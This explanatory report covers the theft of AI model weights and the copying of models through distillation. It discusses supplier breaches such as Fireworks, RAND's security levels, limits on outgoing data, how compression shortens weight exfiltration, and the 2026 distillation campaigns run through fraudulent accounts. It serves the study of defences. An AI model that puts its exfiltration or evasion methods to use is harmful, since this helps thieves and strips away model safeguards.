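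An incomplete model is most likely a checkpoint, a copy of the weights that training software saves at intervals so that a run can resume after a failure. Because Fireworks works mainly with open-weight models, its customers were probably adapting a model that anyone can download. If so, a thief gained only what the customer had added, which might be a valuable skill, such as writing code in one company's style. But it would save a developer short of chips far less computing than a stolen frontier model would.

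Fireworks' investigators attribute the earlier breach to a well-known criminal group that works for money, but the company has not named the group. Claims Journal notes that Fireworks did not say who was responsible for the breach of 24 October, although 杨 attributes both stages to the same kind of criminals. Their business is LLMjacking, which means using stolen keys to run models at the victim's expense or selling that access to others. Such thieves look for working keys and would come across half-trained models by accident.

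Google has traced this trade to financially motivated groups in several regions. TechRadar mentions a Chinese group that cost its victims more than $100,000, though such a group may have no link to the Chinese state.

### Why suppliers widen the target

The attackers stole material from Fireworks' own machines. They also used keys to customers' systems, which the customers had given Fireworks.

Uber had built a cloud storage area for a supplier, which the press later identified as Fireworks. On 7 October, the day after Fireworks discovered the misuse, an attacker used the supplier's credentials to read drivers' licence data there. Uber's alarms did not go off, because the credentials were valid. The supplier told Uber on 9 October, and Uber then cut the connection.

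The coding company Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a store of records showing what Cursor's coding agent had done for users. Some of the records contained other credentials, which gave the attacker access to Cursor's business software and some archived code. On 29 October the attacker used another stolen credential to plant a tampered program in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours. At most 5,000 users received it, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*. Notion, which makes workplace software, says the exposed data included users' conversations with its AI. David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three losses.

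Fireworks was one of many victims that autumn. In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) of the security company Wiz listed nine companies that had disclosed incidents in October. Wiz's count had reached 14 by early November, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Wiz found no flaw common to all of them and too little evidence to blame one group. In two cases Wiz traced, the thief tested the stolen key within 30 minutes, and buyers or resellers later ran up bills totalling more than $100,000 at list prices across the two cases.

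At Railway, which hosts software for developers, intruders copied some source code and studied it for further weaknesses. Railway's engineers spent about 26 hours fighting the intruders, who used AI agents and ran up roughly $740,000 in AI charges. Inc. Russia reports that Railway thinks they may have wanted to resell the keys or train their own models. OpenCode, a coding tool whose users' keys were stolen on 16 October, called its breach a large-scale distillation attack, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026). If that is right, the attackers wanted the models' answers.

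Researchers had warned about model hosts two years earlier. In 2024 a team from Wiz broke into three hosts, Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, and reached what one team member called "millions of confidential AI artifacts like models, data sets, code" (TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024)). Hosts save money by running many customers' jobs on the same machines and relying on software to keep them apart, but the team thought the usual kind of separation was too weak for this. The three companies fixed the flaws the team had reported. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the public models.

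A breach at a supplier can help an attacker even if the supplier has no access to the models. OpenAI disclosed that a breach at Mixpanel, a company that measured how people used OpenAI's website, may have exposed the names, email addresses and approximate locations of developers who use its models. Such information is useful for phishing emails, the method SweetSpecter used.

Cloud companies are the most important suppliers to frontier laboratories. Laboratories rent much of their computing power from them and sell many of their models through services such as Amazon's and Microsoft's, so working copies of the weights are held in data centres run by other companies. The large cloud companies have far more security experience than a young start-up like Fireworks, but each additional company that holds the weights adds employees, software and subcontractors, only some of which the developer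 can inspect. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) mentions attempts by a group aligned with the Chinese state to compromise software companies through their suppliers, though it does not connect these attempts with Fireworks.

### RAND's security levels

The protection a laboratory's weights need depends on which attackers it is trying to stop. RAND, an American research organisation that works largely for the US government, published a scale for this in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues. The report defines five classes of attacker by the effort each can put into one operation. A system has a given security level if it can probably stop attackers in the corresponding class.

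| Security level | Attackers it can probably stop | Effort they can put into one operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people for several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading states' cyber agencies in their routine work | A hundred people for a year, up to $10 million |
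| SL5 | The most capable states, when the target is a top priority | A thousand people for years, up to $1 billion |

The higher classes also have capabilities that money alone cannot buy. A state can recruit or threaten an employee, tap communication cables, search a traveller's laptop at the border and promise its hackers that they will not go to prison.

RAND judged that laboratories could take many of the measures for the lower levels immediately, such as storing the weights in fewer places and restricting who could read them. SL5 was not achievable in 2024 and would take years of development, and RAND thought laboratories would need help from national security agencies. The laboratories would also need, among other things, isolated networks for training and research, physical limits on how much data can leave, and new hardware that stores the weights and lets users only query the model.

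The incidents of 2026 suggest that attackers can now do more with the budgets in the table. Hacktron reached OpenAI's code after spending less than $3,000 on AI, an SL2 budget. Its researchers were more skilled than the table's lone professional, and the code repository reportedly holds no weights, so the result does not show that OpenAI's weights are only at SL1. But RAND estimated the effort an attack requires before AI agents could do much of the work. A laboratory that reached SL3 by the standards of 2024 may now face criminals with capabilities that only states had then.

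A security level also applies only to a particular copy of the weights. If a developer protects the copy at its own site to SL4 and a host protects another to SL2, a thief has more reason to target the host. Judging by the motive Fireworks' investigators describe, even a host that attracts only criminals needs something close to SL3.

### What developers have committed to, and who checks

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses RAND's scale directly. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* of 2025 recommends a level for each dangerous capability, from SL2 for a model that could help significantly with cyberattacks to SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. The recommendations are for the whole industry, and Google points out that stronger security at one company achieves less if others don't follow.

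Anthropic uses its own scale. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced protections against theft by criminal groups and other non-state attackers, including more than a hundred security controls. The protections did not cover sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. This is roughly SL3, without the harder insider cases that RAND includes at that level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires stronger security for models that the company rates "High" in dangerous capabilities, but does not tie the requirement to a RAND level. None of the three documents claims SL5.

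Each company largely decides for itself whether it has met its standard. Auditors certify parts of a company's security, but the common certificates cover general good practice and provide little evidence of whether a determined state could take a particular file. David similarly argues that an AI supplier's customers need to know what the supplier holds and what else it can reach. Hacktron and Cathedral tested real defences and published embarrassing results, but neither reached any weights.

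The tools for properly checking laboratories' defences are still being developed. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than twenty leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. Protocols for auditing AI companies ranked seventh in importance, and specifications for top-tier red-teaming, in which hired attackers test the defences, ranked second in cost-effectiveness. The paper concludes that AI companies and governments have yet to adopt "systematic, sustainable practices".

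Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells audits and red-teaming to AI laboratories, and they disclose that the recommendations could expand its market. RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. The experts' top choice, a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI, is not something Irregular sells. It fits the authors' view that no single company can handle the threats laboratories face from states.

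### The main defences and their costs to researchers

The simplest protection is to keep few copies of the weights, because three closely watched systems are easier to guard than thirty. But researchers like to run experiments wherever chips are available, and they constantly produce new versions of a model. If only one cluster may hold the weights, they have to wait for it while chips elsewhere sit idle. A company that sells its model worldwide also wants copies near its customers.

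Under two-person approval, an employee can copy or read the weights only after a second employee has reviewed the request and agreed. Someone like Ding would have needed an accomplice or a convincing lie each time. If a laboratory handles 300 requests a day and each takes five minutes to check properly, the work occupies about three people full time. Delay is a bigger problem, since a researcher whose run crashes at night may have to wait until morning for approval. Approvers who see hundreds of harmless requests also tend to stop reading them.

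Confidential computing protects weights while a model is running. Ordinary encryption protects a stored file, but a computer has to decrypt the file to use it, and anyone who controls the computer can then read it. Chips built for confidential computing decrypt the data only inside a protected area, and they receive the key only after proving that they are running approved software. This would help against an intruder who gets into a host's machines with valid credentials. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' survey ranked it fourth in importance. Confidential computing slows some work down, and engineers find faults harder to diagnose because they cannot look at the memory. They must also get every software change approved before the chips will run it. The protection fails if the approved software has a flaw that lets the weights out.

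The same experts ranked a tamper-proof module for storing weights eighth. It would go further, since the weights would never leave the hardware and even the laboratory's own staff could only send questions and receive answers. That suits a finished product but hardly research, in which people constantly examine and change the weights.

### Limits on outgoing data

The size of model weights makes them harder to steal. At one byte per weight, the trillion-weight model described earlier takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a connection that carries 1 gigabit a second, the transfer takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, and could finish before night staff have investigated an alarm. If the laboratory limits outgoing traffic to 1 megabyte a second, the transfer takes a million seconds, or 11.6 days. Simple equipment at the edge of the network can enforce this limit, which works even against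 an intruder nobody has noticed.

Limiting how much data can leave a server slows the theft of model weights, and the limit can be low because customers need little data. A person reading a model's answer receives perhaps 50 bytes of text a second, so a server answering a thousand people at once sends about 50 kilobytes a second. At that limit, copying a terabyte of weights off the server would take about 231 days.

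The laboratory has to limit outgoing data separately for each group of machines that holds the weights, because a limit on the whole company would be almost useless. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume a service with 100 million daily users who each receive about ten pages of text, or 30 kilobytes. That adds up to 3 terabytes a day, three times the size of the model. Pictures, speech and video add much more. They estimate that a user who also receives half an hour each of speech and video a day needs about 38,000 times as much data as one who only reads. They therefore suggest separating the machines that hold the language model from those that produce video and sound.

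The limit hinders researchers most when they have a good reason to move weights. Copying a model to another data centre normally takes a couple of hours, but would take almost 12 days at 1 megabyte a second. Laboratories therefore have to make exceptions, and must guard each one against misuse. The limit also does not stop an insider who can plug in a portable drive, so laboratories need locked rooms and disabled ports as well.

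### How compression weakens the limits

A thief who can make the file smaller needs less time to send it. Companies already shrink models to run them more cheaply, usually by storing each weight less precisely, but they stop when the model becomes slow or unreliable. Brown and colleagues realised that a thief can shrink the model further, because the stolen copy does not have to work until the thief has repaired it with some additional training.

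They tested this on two small open-weight models. They compressed the smaller one, which had 1.5 billion weights of 16 bits each, to 1.15 bits per weight. They then repaired it by training it on a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent as much data as the original training used. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where guessing scores about 25 per cent, the repaired model scored 54.9 per cent, compared with 56.5 before compression. A model of the same design that started from random weights and received the same repair training scored no better than guessing, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed file.

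The paper puts the reduction at 16 times, though the figures work out to about 14. A laboratory that already stores its weights at 8 bits would get only half that reduction. At 1.15 bits per weight, the trillion-weight model described above would take up 144 gigabytes, about a seventh of its original size.

| Limit on outgoing data | 1 terabyte | 144 gigabytes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 19 minutes |
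| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 1.7 days |
| 50 kilobytes a second | 231 days | 33 days |

How much this matters depends on how well the laboratory watches its network. If it has a 1 per cent chance of detecting the thief on any given day, the thief has about a 10 per cent chance (0.99²³¹) of completing the 231-day transfer. Compression, which shortens the transfer to 33 days, raises that to about 72 per cent. Brown and colleagues assume a daily detection chance of only 0.1 per cent, at which even the slow transfer succeeds about 79 per cent of the time. A limit slows the transfer, but this helps little unless someone uses the extra time to search for the intruder.

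Compression may not work as well on a frontier model. The larger test model, with 7 billion weights, did much worse than the smaller one. Its score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent at about 1.5 bits per weight and to 65.5 per cent at about 3 bits. The researchers had repaired it with only 50 million tokens, a twentieth of what the smaller model received, which may explain the fall. The paper also suggests that a model with 70 billion weights could shrink by a factor of 160, but this is based on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, and nobody tested that model's answers. A multiple-choice test is also a poor measure of performance on long programming tasks, in which small errors accumulate, and those tasks are a large part of what makes a frontier model worth stealing.

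The paper's model of the theft also leaves out some of the thief's difficulties. Compressing a huge file uses computing power on the victim's own machines, which somebody might notice, and the assumed risk of detection stays the same however much the thief does. The paper still gives laboratories good reason to set limits with a margin. A limit meant to delay a thief for six months should do so even for a file several times smaller than the uncompressed weights.

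Brown and colleagues also tested three defences that change the weights themselves. Training a model to resist compression helped only a little, making it 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. Another defence regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces taken at different times should not fit together. The researchers found that a thief could largely undo this for a single layer, but that recovering a whole model was much harder.

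Their preferred defence was a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records when and where a copy was made. Adding one to the single layer they tried took a tenth of a second. It survived further training on 1.2 million tokens, far fewer than the billion needed to repair the small compressed model, and they did not test deliberate attempts to remove it. A watermark does not prevent theft, but it could show which copy a thief took, and so whether the loss occurred at the laboratory or at one of its hosts. The owner can read it only after obtaining the stolen weights, which an intelligence agency that runs the model only for itself is unlikely to let anyone see.

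## Copying models through their answers: the distillation campaigns of 2024 to 2026

A developer that cannot get a competitor's weights can still ask the competitor's model questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. American AI companies have accused Chinese developers of collecting tens of millions of answers this way, mostly through accounts opened under false pretences, and in September 2026 three US agencies named six Chinese companies. There is good evidence that Chinese developers have distilled American models, but much weaker evidence that their own models depend on it or that the Chinese government was involved.

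### From questions to a trained student

Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition models, according to Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. Google's researchers wanted to pass the abilities of a large model, the teacher, to a smaller and cheaper one, the student. Google still uses distillation to make its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. With language models, developers often use the technique to produce training data.

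The developer first chooses a large number of questions that exercise the skill it wants to copy, such as debugging programs. The questions have to vary, because a student model trained on a thousand versions of one question learns little else. The teacher model can also generate new questions.

Next the developer collects the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. If the teacher solves a mathematics problem in ten written steps, the student can learn a method that works on other problems, rather than the single fact it would learn from a bare "42". The developer then discards bad answers, which is easy where a computer can check the result or run the program.

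Finally, the developer trains the student on the pairs of questions and answers, adjusting its weights to make it more likely to write what the teacher wrote. The student has usually already been through its own main training run, and the teacher's answers shorten the tuning that follows. This is why Toner says that distillation cannot "steal" a model wholesale and only lets a developer speed up or skip certain phases.

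A teacher can also grade a student's repeated attempts at a problem, and the training software then reinforces the better ones. Because recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one, a student trained this way can become better at a task than its teacher.

### What the text leaves out

A language model generates text one token at a time. For each token, it calculates a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, often 100,000 or more, and then picks one. Anyone with the weights can see all these probabilities, but a customer usually receives only the text, or at most the probabilities of the few most likely tokens.

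Suppose the teacher is continuing the sentence "Take the tablets" and gives "daily" a probability of 50 per cent, "twice" 30, "with" 19 and "never" 1. A developer with full access can see all four probabilities, and the student's error at this step is −Σ p log q, where p is the teacher's probability for each word and q is the student's. Training then moves all four of the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. A developer with only the text sees just the word the teacher happened to produce, say "daily", and the error is −log q for that word.

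Averaged over many samples, the two errors are equal, so text alone gives the same result, but more slowly. To estimate the 30 per cent to within about 3 percentage points, a developer with only text would need roughly 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.03² ≈ 233 answers to the same question, compared with one answer with full access.

In practice nobody asks the same question 233 times. Distillation from text still works because a model learns similar things from similar questions, and because in mathematics or programming a correct answer matters more than the exact probability of each word. Full probabilities are also hard to use if the two models divide text into different tokens. But the comparison gives one reason why stolen weights are worth more than even a very large collection of answers.

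### Why American agencies call it extraction

Google Threat Intelligence Group observed in February 2026 that thieves no longer need to break into a system to obtain certain AI capabilities, because they can distil a commercial model through ordinary customer access. Google still considers this practice, which it calls "model extraction", a form of intellectual property theft.

The US government adopted similar language in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory dated 8 September from the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to companies extracting "restricted proprietary functionalities and capabilities" from models they have no permission to use, so "extraction" refers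 to the capabilities the student model gains rather than how the company got access.

Whether distillation counts as adversarial depends partly on how the model was accessed. Just Security, a law and policy website, calls the campaigns disclosed in February adversarial because they relied on fraudulent accounts, infrastructure for evading detection and deliberate circumvention of defences. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, likewise distinguishes "authorized" from "adversarial" distillation.

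Distillation also matters to national security agencies because, Anthropic and OpenAI argue, a student model seldom inherits its teacher's safeguards. Models are trained to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, and a developer that collects only useful answers will not copy those refusals. The developer can still train the student to refuse such requests, so the risk depends on whether it does.

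The legal case against distillation is weaker than the word "theft" implies. The three American companies treat it as a breach of their terms of service, which Toner describes as a contractual violation. She adds that distillation which recreates a competitor's training data might count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means, but that is much less settled than copying a thousand confidential files, as Ding did. Fortune (2026) also asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. The question is awkward for the companies because they trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission.

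### The companies' accusations

The first accusations were against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose reasoning model R1 attracted worldwide attention in January 2025. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but Fortune (2025) noted that he did not go into detail. OpenAI and Microsoft opened an investigation.

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through outside services that hid where the requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect answers automatically. It traced most distillation to China and some to Russia.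 Bloomberg's report does not give the number of questions or accounts.

Google published its findings on the same day. In one campaign, somebody sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to get it to reveal its full reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attempt as it happened and protected the reasoning. It blamed private companies and researchers around the world but named no country, so the case should not be listed as a Chinese campaign, as it sometimes is. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) called the report a self-assessment that casts Google as both victim and hero.

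Anthropic gave the most detail. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, it accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a June letter in which the company accused the technology group Alibaba of an even larger campaign. In the letter, sent to senators and White House officials, Anthropic blamed operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

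| Accused by Anthropic | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts | Details |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Part of about 24,000 | Reasoning, and grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Part of about 24,000 | Coding, data analysis, images, use of software tools |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Part of about 24,000 | Coding and use of software tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 22 April to 5 June 2026 |

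DeepSeek, the most famous of the accused, accounts for less than 1 per cent of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February, and MiniMax for almost 80 per cent. The total is therefore a poor measure of DeepSeek's campaign, which may still have been harmful because a few thousand well-chosen reasoning examples can teach a student model a lot.

It is also unclear how many of the exchanges were used to train a model. Anthropic found one resale network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Such services have many ordinary customers because Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. Lawfare reports that professors, students, programmers and hobbyists pay for them. Anthropic has not explained how it separated these customers' requests from the laboratories', or whether all 24,000 accounts sent mainly distillation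 traffic.

Some of the laboratories' own requests may have been ordinary work too. The American agencies say MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write and improve its internal software. This breaks Anthropic's rules, but using Claude to fix a bug is not necessarily distillation.

Anthropic says it identified each of the three laboratories "with high confidence". It compared internet addresses, the technical data attached to requests and the infrastructure behind them. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It checked the timing of MiniMax's campaign against the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

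That sudden switch suggests a coordinated effort. A reseller changing its default model could cause a similar jump, but that would be unlikely to explain the match with MiniMax's product plans. If the records are as Anthropic describes them, they are stronger evidence than the case against SweetSpecter, because they point to named employers rather than only to a language and a list of victims.

The details of these campaigns do not point to the Chinese state. The most political one is that DeepSeek asked Claude for harmless replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own model to avoid censored topics. Chinese rules require companies to keep their chatbots within censorship limits, so a private company would have wanted those replies even if no official had asked for them.

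### The advisory of 8 September

The White House took up the accusations on 23 April 2026. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and techniques for jailbreaking models to extract proprietary information, in a memo quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he warned the campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

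The September advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, the six have taken "billions of tokens" from American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies list the models each company used and the skills it wanted. They say, for example, that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its leading model, Kimi K3. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that by mid-2026, Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning.

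The agencies say much of the traffic passed through "transfer stations", resale services that relay questions and answers between users in China and an American company, so that the company sees only the reseller's account. Lawfare compares them to OpenRouter, a legitimate service that gives customers access to many companies' models, except that transfer stations also hide where requests come from. The Chinese companies reportedly saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among their developers. A subscription has a flat price up to a usage limit, so each request is cheapest when the subscription is used to that limit.

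#### Dates that do not fit

At least eight of the twelve American models on the agencies' list for DeepSeek came out after the DeepSeek models they were allegedly used to train. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled the twelve between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, the model on which R1 is based. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month. Two of the eight, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and late September 2025, which is also after the period the agencies give.

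DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, so the agencies may have used "R1 and V3" to mean whole model families. That could account for some of the later teacher models, but not for GPT-5, which came out after the last update to R1. The accusation could still be true despite the mistake, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o were both available in 2024. But the mistake suggests that somebody combined records of which models DeepSeek used with assumptions about what it used them for.

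Moonshot's list has a different weakness. It includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can distil without a false account, and GPT-3, which was long obsolete by mid-2025, when the agencies say the campaign began. A developer might query all these models simply to compare them with its own.

#### The "critical core"

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development rather than a supplement to it. They infer this from the "sheer scale" and the sophistication of the campaigns.

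The amount of data alone cannot support that conclusion. Five billion tokens would be 0.05 per cent of the ten trillion in the example training run described at the beginning. But tuning data can matter far more than its share suggests, so the small percentage does not prove the agencies wrong. To judge whether the American answers were the core or a supplement, one would have to know how good the models would be without them, and the agencies offer no estimate.

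They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had already stated in its paper that the figure covers only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments.

#### What the government knew

The advisory states that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". American intelligence agencies use "likely" in their assessments to mean a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. If the advisory follows that standard, it implies a 20 to 45 per cent chance that the government did not know.

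Knowing about the practice is also not the same as directing or paying for it, and it amounts to tolerance only if officials could have stopped the practice and chose not to. Officials in Beijing certainly knew about the accusations by the spring of 2026, because the Chinese embassy had dismissed the White House memo as "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Knowledge of the practice in 2024 would mean more, but the agencies do not say what they base their judgment on or what period it covers.

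The Chinese state may well benefit from distillation. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes a Chinese military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan that has worked with a company on a system using DeepSeek's model. This doesn't show that the military ordered DeepSeek to distil Claude, because the model is popular in China and anyone can download it.

### What outsiders can check

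Anthropic published totals, a description of its methods and one approximate example of a suspicious prompt. It did not publish account records, internet addresses or the names of the researchers it identified, although it says it shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list models and skills without account data or an explanation of how they traced the requests. Publishing such details would invade customers' privacy and help the next campaign avoid detection, but without them outsiders have to take the numbers on trust.

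The accusers compete with the companies they accuse. OpenAI and Anthropic charge for their best models, while many Chinese models are free to download, and Taipei Times notes that distillation could therefore threaten the American companies' business. Anthropic has also campaigned for chip export controls and cites distillation in support of them. It argues that if much of the progress in Chinese models comes from American ones, that progress doesn't prove the controls have failed, and that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. Both arguments are reasonable, but they give Anthropic a motive to present distillation as important.

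None of this casts doubt on the basic accusation. Three competing American companies report similar practices, and OpenAI in effect admitted in its memo that its defences had not stopped the problem. Toner sees "strong evidence" that Chinese companies distil American models, but she relies largely on the three companies' reports, so her judgment is not separate confirmation. The agencies presumably have their own intelligence, but the advisory does not show which of its statements come from that and which from the companies. It does more than repeat Anthropic's complaints, though, since it dates Alibaba's distillation to late 2025, months before the campaign in Anthropic's letter.

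The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* considers it likely that DeepSeek used distillation, because the alternative was to pay people to write and rate large numbers of answers. It proposes distilling various models into newly trained ones and seeing what abilities the new models acquire. The experiment would not require anyone's secret records, and it could show that distillation would have been enough to produce a given result, but not that DeepSeek used it.

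Chinese models have sometimes generated text identifying themselves as ChatGPT or Claude. This is poor evidence of distillation, because the web is full of copied chatbot answers and a model can learn the name from ordinary web pages.

### Replies from China

China's Commerce Ministry answered the advisory a day later. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), a spokesperson called the accusation "baseless" and described distillation as "a neutral technical method" that companies everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry accused American AI companies of abusing their position by writing broad geographical restrictions into their terms, and accused the US government of using its security agencies to protect private businesses. The ministry, which had already complained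 of threatened sanctions, offered talks but promised countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, credited China's AI to "technological self-reliance", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The state newspaper Global Times wrote in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory "provided no evidence". That goes too far, because a critic can check the advisory's list of models and dates, but the agencies did publish little that would prove their case.

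The Commerce Ministry does not explicitly deny that Chinese companies distilled American models. It rejects the description "industrial-scale" but defends the practice, which suggests that some distillation took place.

The ministry's charge of double standards has some force. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. No joint advisory followed that admission. The ministry's own example, that American companies distil Chinese models, is weaker. Many Chinese developers publish their weights under licences that permit this, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 explicitly allows distillation, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid it.

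The six companies did not respond to questions about the advisory, according to Bloomberg's *China ‘willing’ to hold AI talks with US despite row over models* (2026). They may have been following legal advice or may have wanted to leave the matter to Beijing, so their silence is not an admission.

DeepSeek had addressed the question before, when the journal Nature published its paper on R1 in September 2025. It told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the underlying model had been trained on web pages containing text generated by those models. The paper attributes R1's reasoning mainly to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at problems with checkable answers. This account is plausible, partly because OpenAI's first reasoning model, the obvious one to copy at the time, showed users only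 a summary of its reasoning.

However, the denial covers only reasoning examples from one company, whereas the agencies also mention legal tasks, creative writing and other companies' models. Yusuf Mahmood, a critic of the Chinese laboratories, calls R1 the product of the first highly publicised distillation attack (Mahmood, 2026). He told Congress that DeepSeek had described in a paper how it used external data to improve R1. "External data" could mean another company's answers or public datasets.

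### How much distillation explains

Toner thinks distillation is probably not the only, or even the main, reason Chinese developers are so close behind American ones. She says its importance is "not clear" from public information and warns that policymakers would make mistakes if they assumed that Chinese progress came from theft alone. Her view is somewhat more credible because she favours better protection for American companies and has no obvious reason to play the problem down.

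*The distillation panic*, published in the AI newsletter Interconnects, explains why the effect is hard to isolate. A developer might use GPT to produce examples for training a small model that turns PDF files into clean text, run that model on a huge library of documents, and then train a large new model on the result. GPT helped prepare the training data, but the large model learned from the documents and was never trained on GPT's answers. An accuser could describe the large model as distilled from GPT, and its developer could deny it with equal justification.

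CNAS disagrees and argues that distillation gives Chinese developers a reliable way to be "an even faster follower". This seems right, because a developer that can query each new American model on the day of its release will learn some of its skills sooner than one that has to rediscover them. But it is unclear how much sooner, and saving a few weeks would have different consequences from saving a year.

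On the day the advisory appeared, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." That would be true only of a developer that did nothing but imitate. A developer could get ahead by combining answers from several teacher models, or by starting from those answers and continuing with reinforcement learning on problems a computer can check. Bessent's claim is also hard to reconcile with the advisory, since a technique that could never bring China level with the United States would pose little threat to American technological leadership.

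### Safeguards and their limits

The simplest safeguard is to check who opens an account. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types that fraudsters had exploited most. The agencies recommend stronger identity checks more broadly. Stronger checks make accounts more expensive to obtain, but resellers can find real people willing to lend their identities. A company that demands documents from every customer will also lose honest customers to a rival that doesn't ask for them.

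Companies also look for patterns in what customers do. Help Net Security lists some warning signs from the advisory, such as accounts that are busy around the clock, new subscriptions that reach their limit immediately and groups of accounts that behave alike. Checking accounts one by one would miss a lot. Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million exchanges, over 25,000 accounts and 45 days, average about 26 per account per day, fewer than many programmers make in a morning. The pattern shows only when someone compares thousands of accounts, and it is harder to see if the operator divides the work between several companies. For this reason the agencies want model developers, cloud companies and resellers to share what they find. Toner prefers such sharing to measures aimed at distillation alone because it also helps against other misuse.

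Even good detection produces many false alarms. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, 25,000 of which belong to distillers, and its software catches 90 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It will flag 22,500 distiller accounts and 99,750 legitimate ones, so about four out of five flagged accounts will be legitimate. Toner similarly warns that stricter measures would probably create barriers to normal commercial use.

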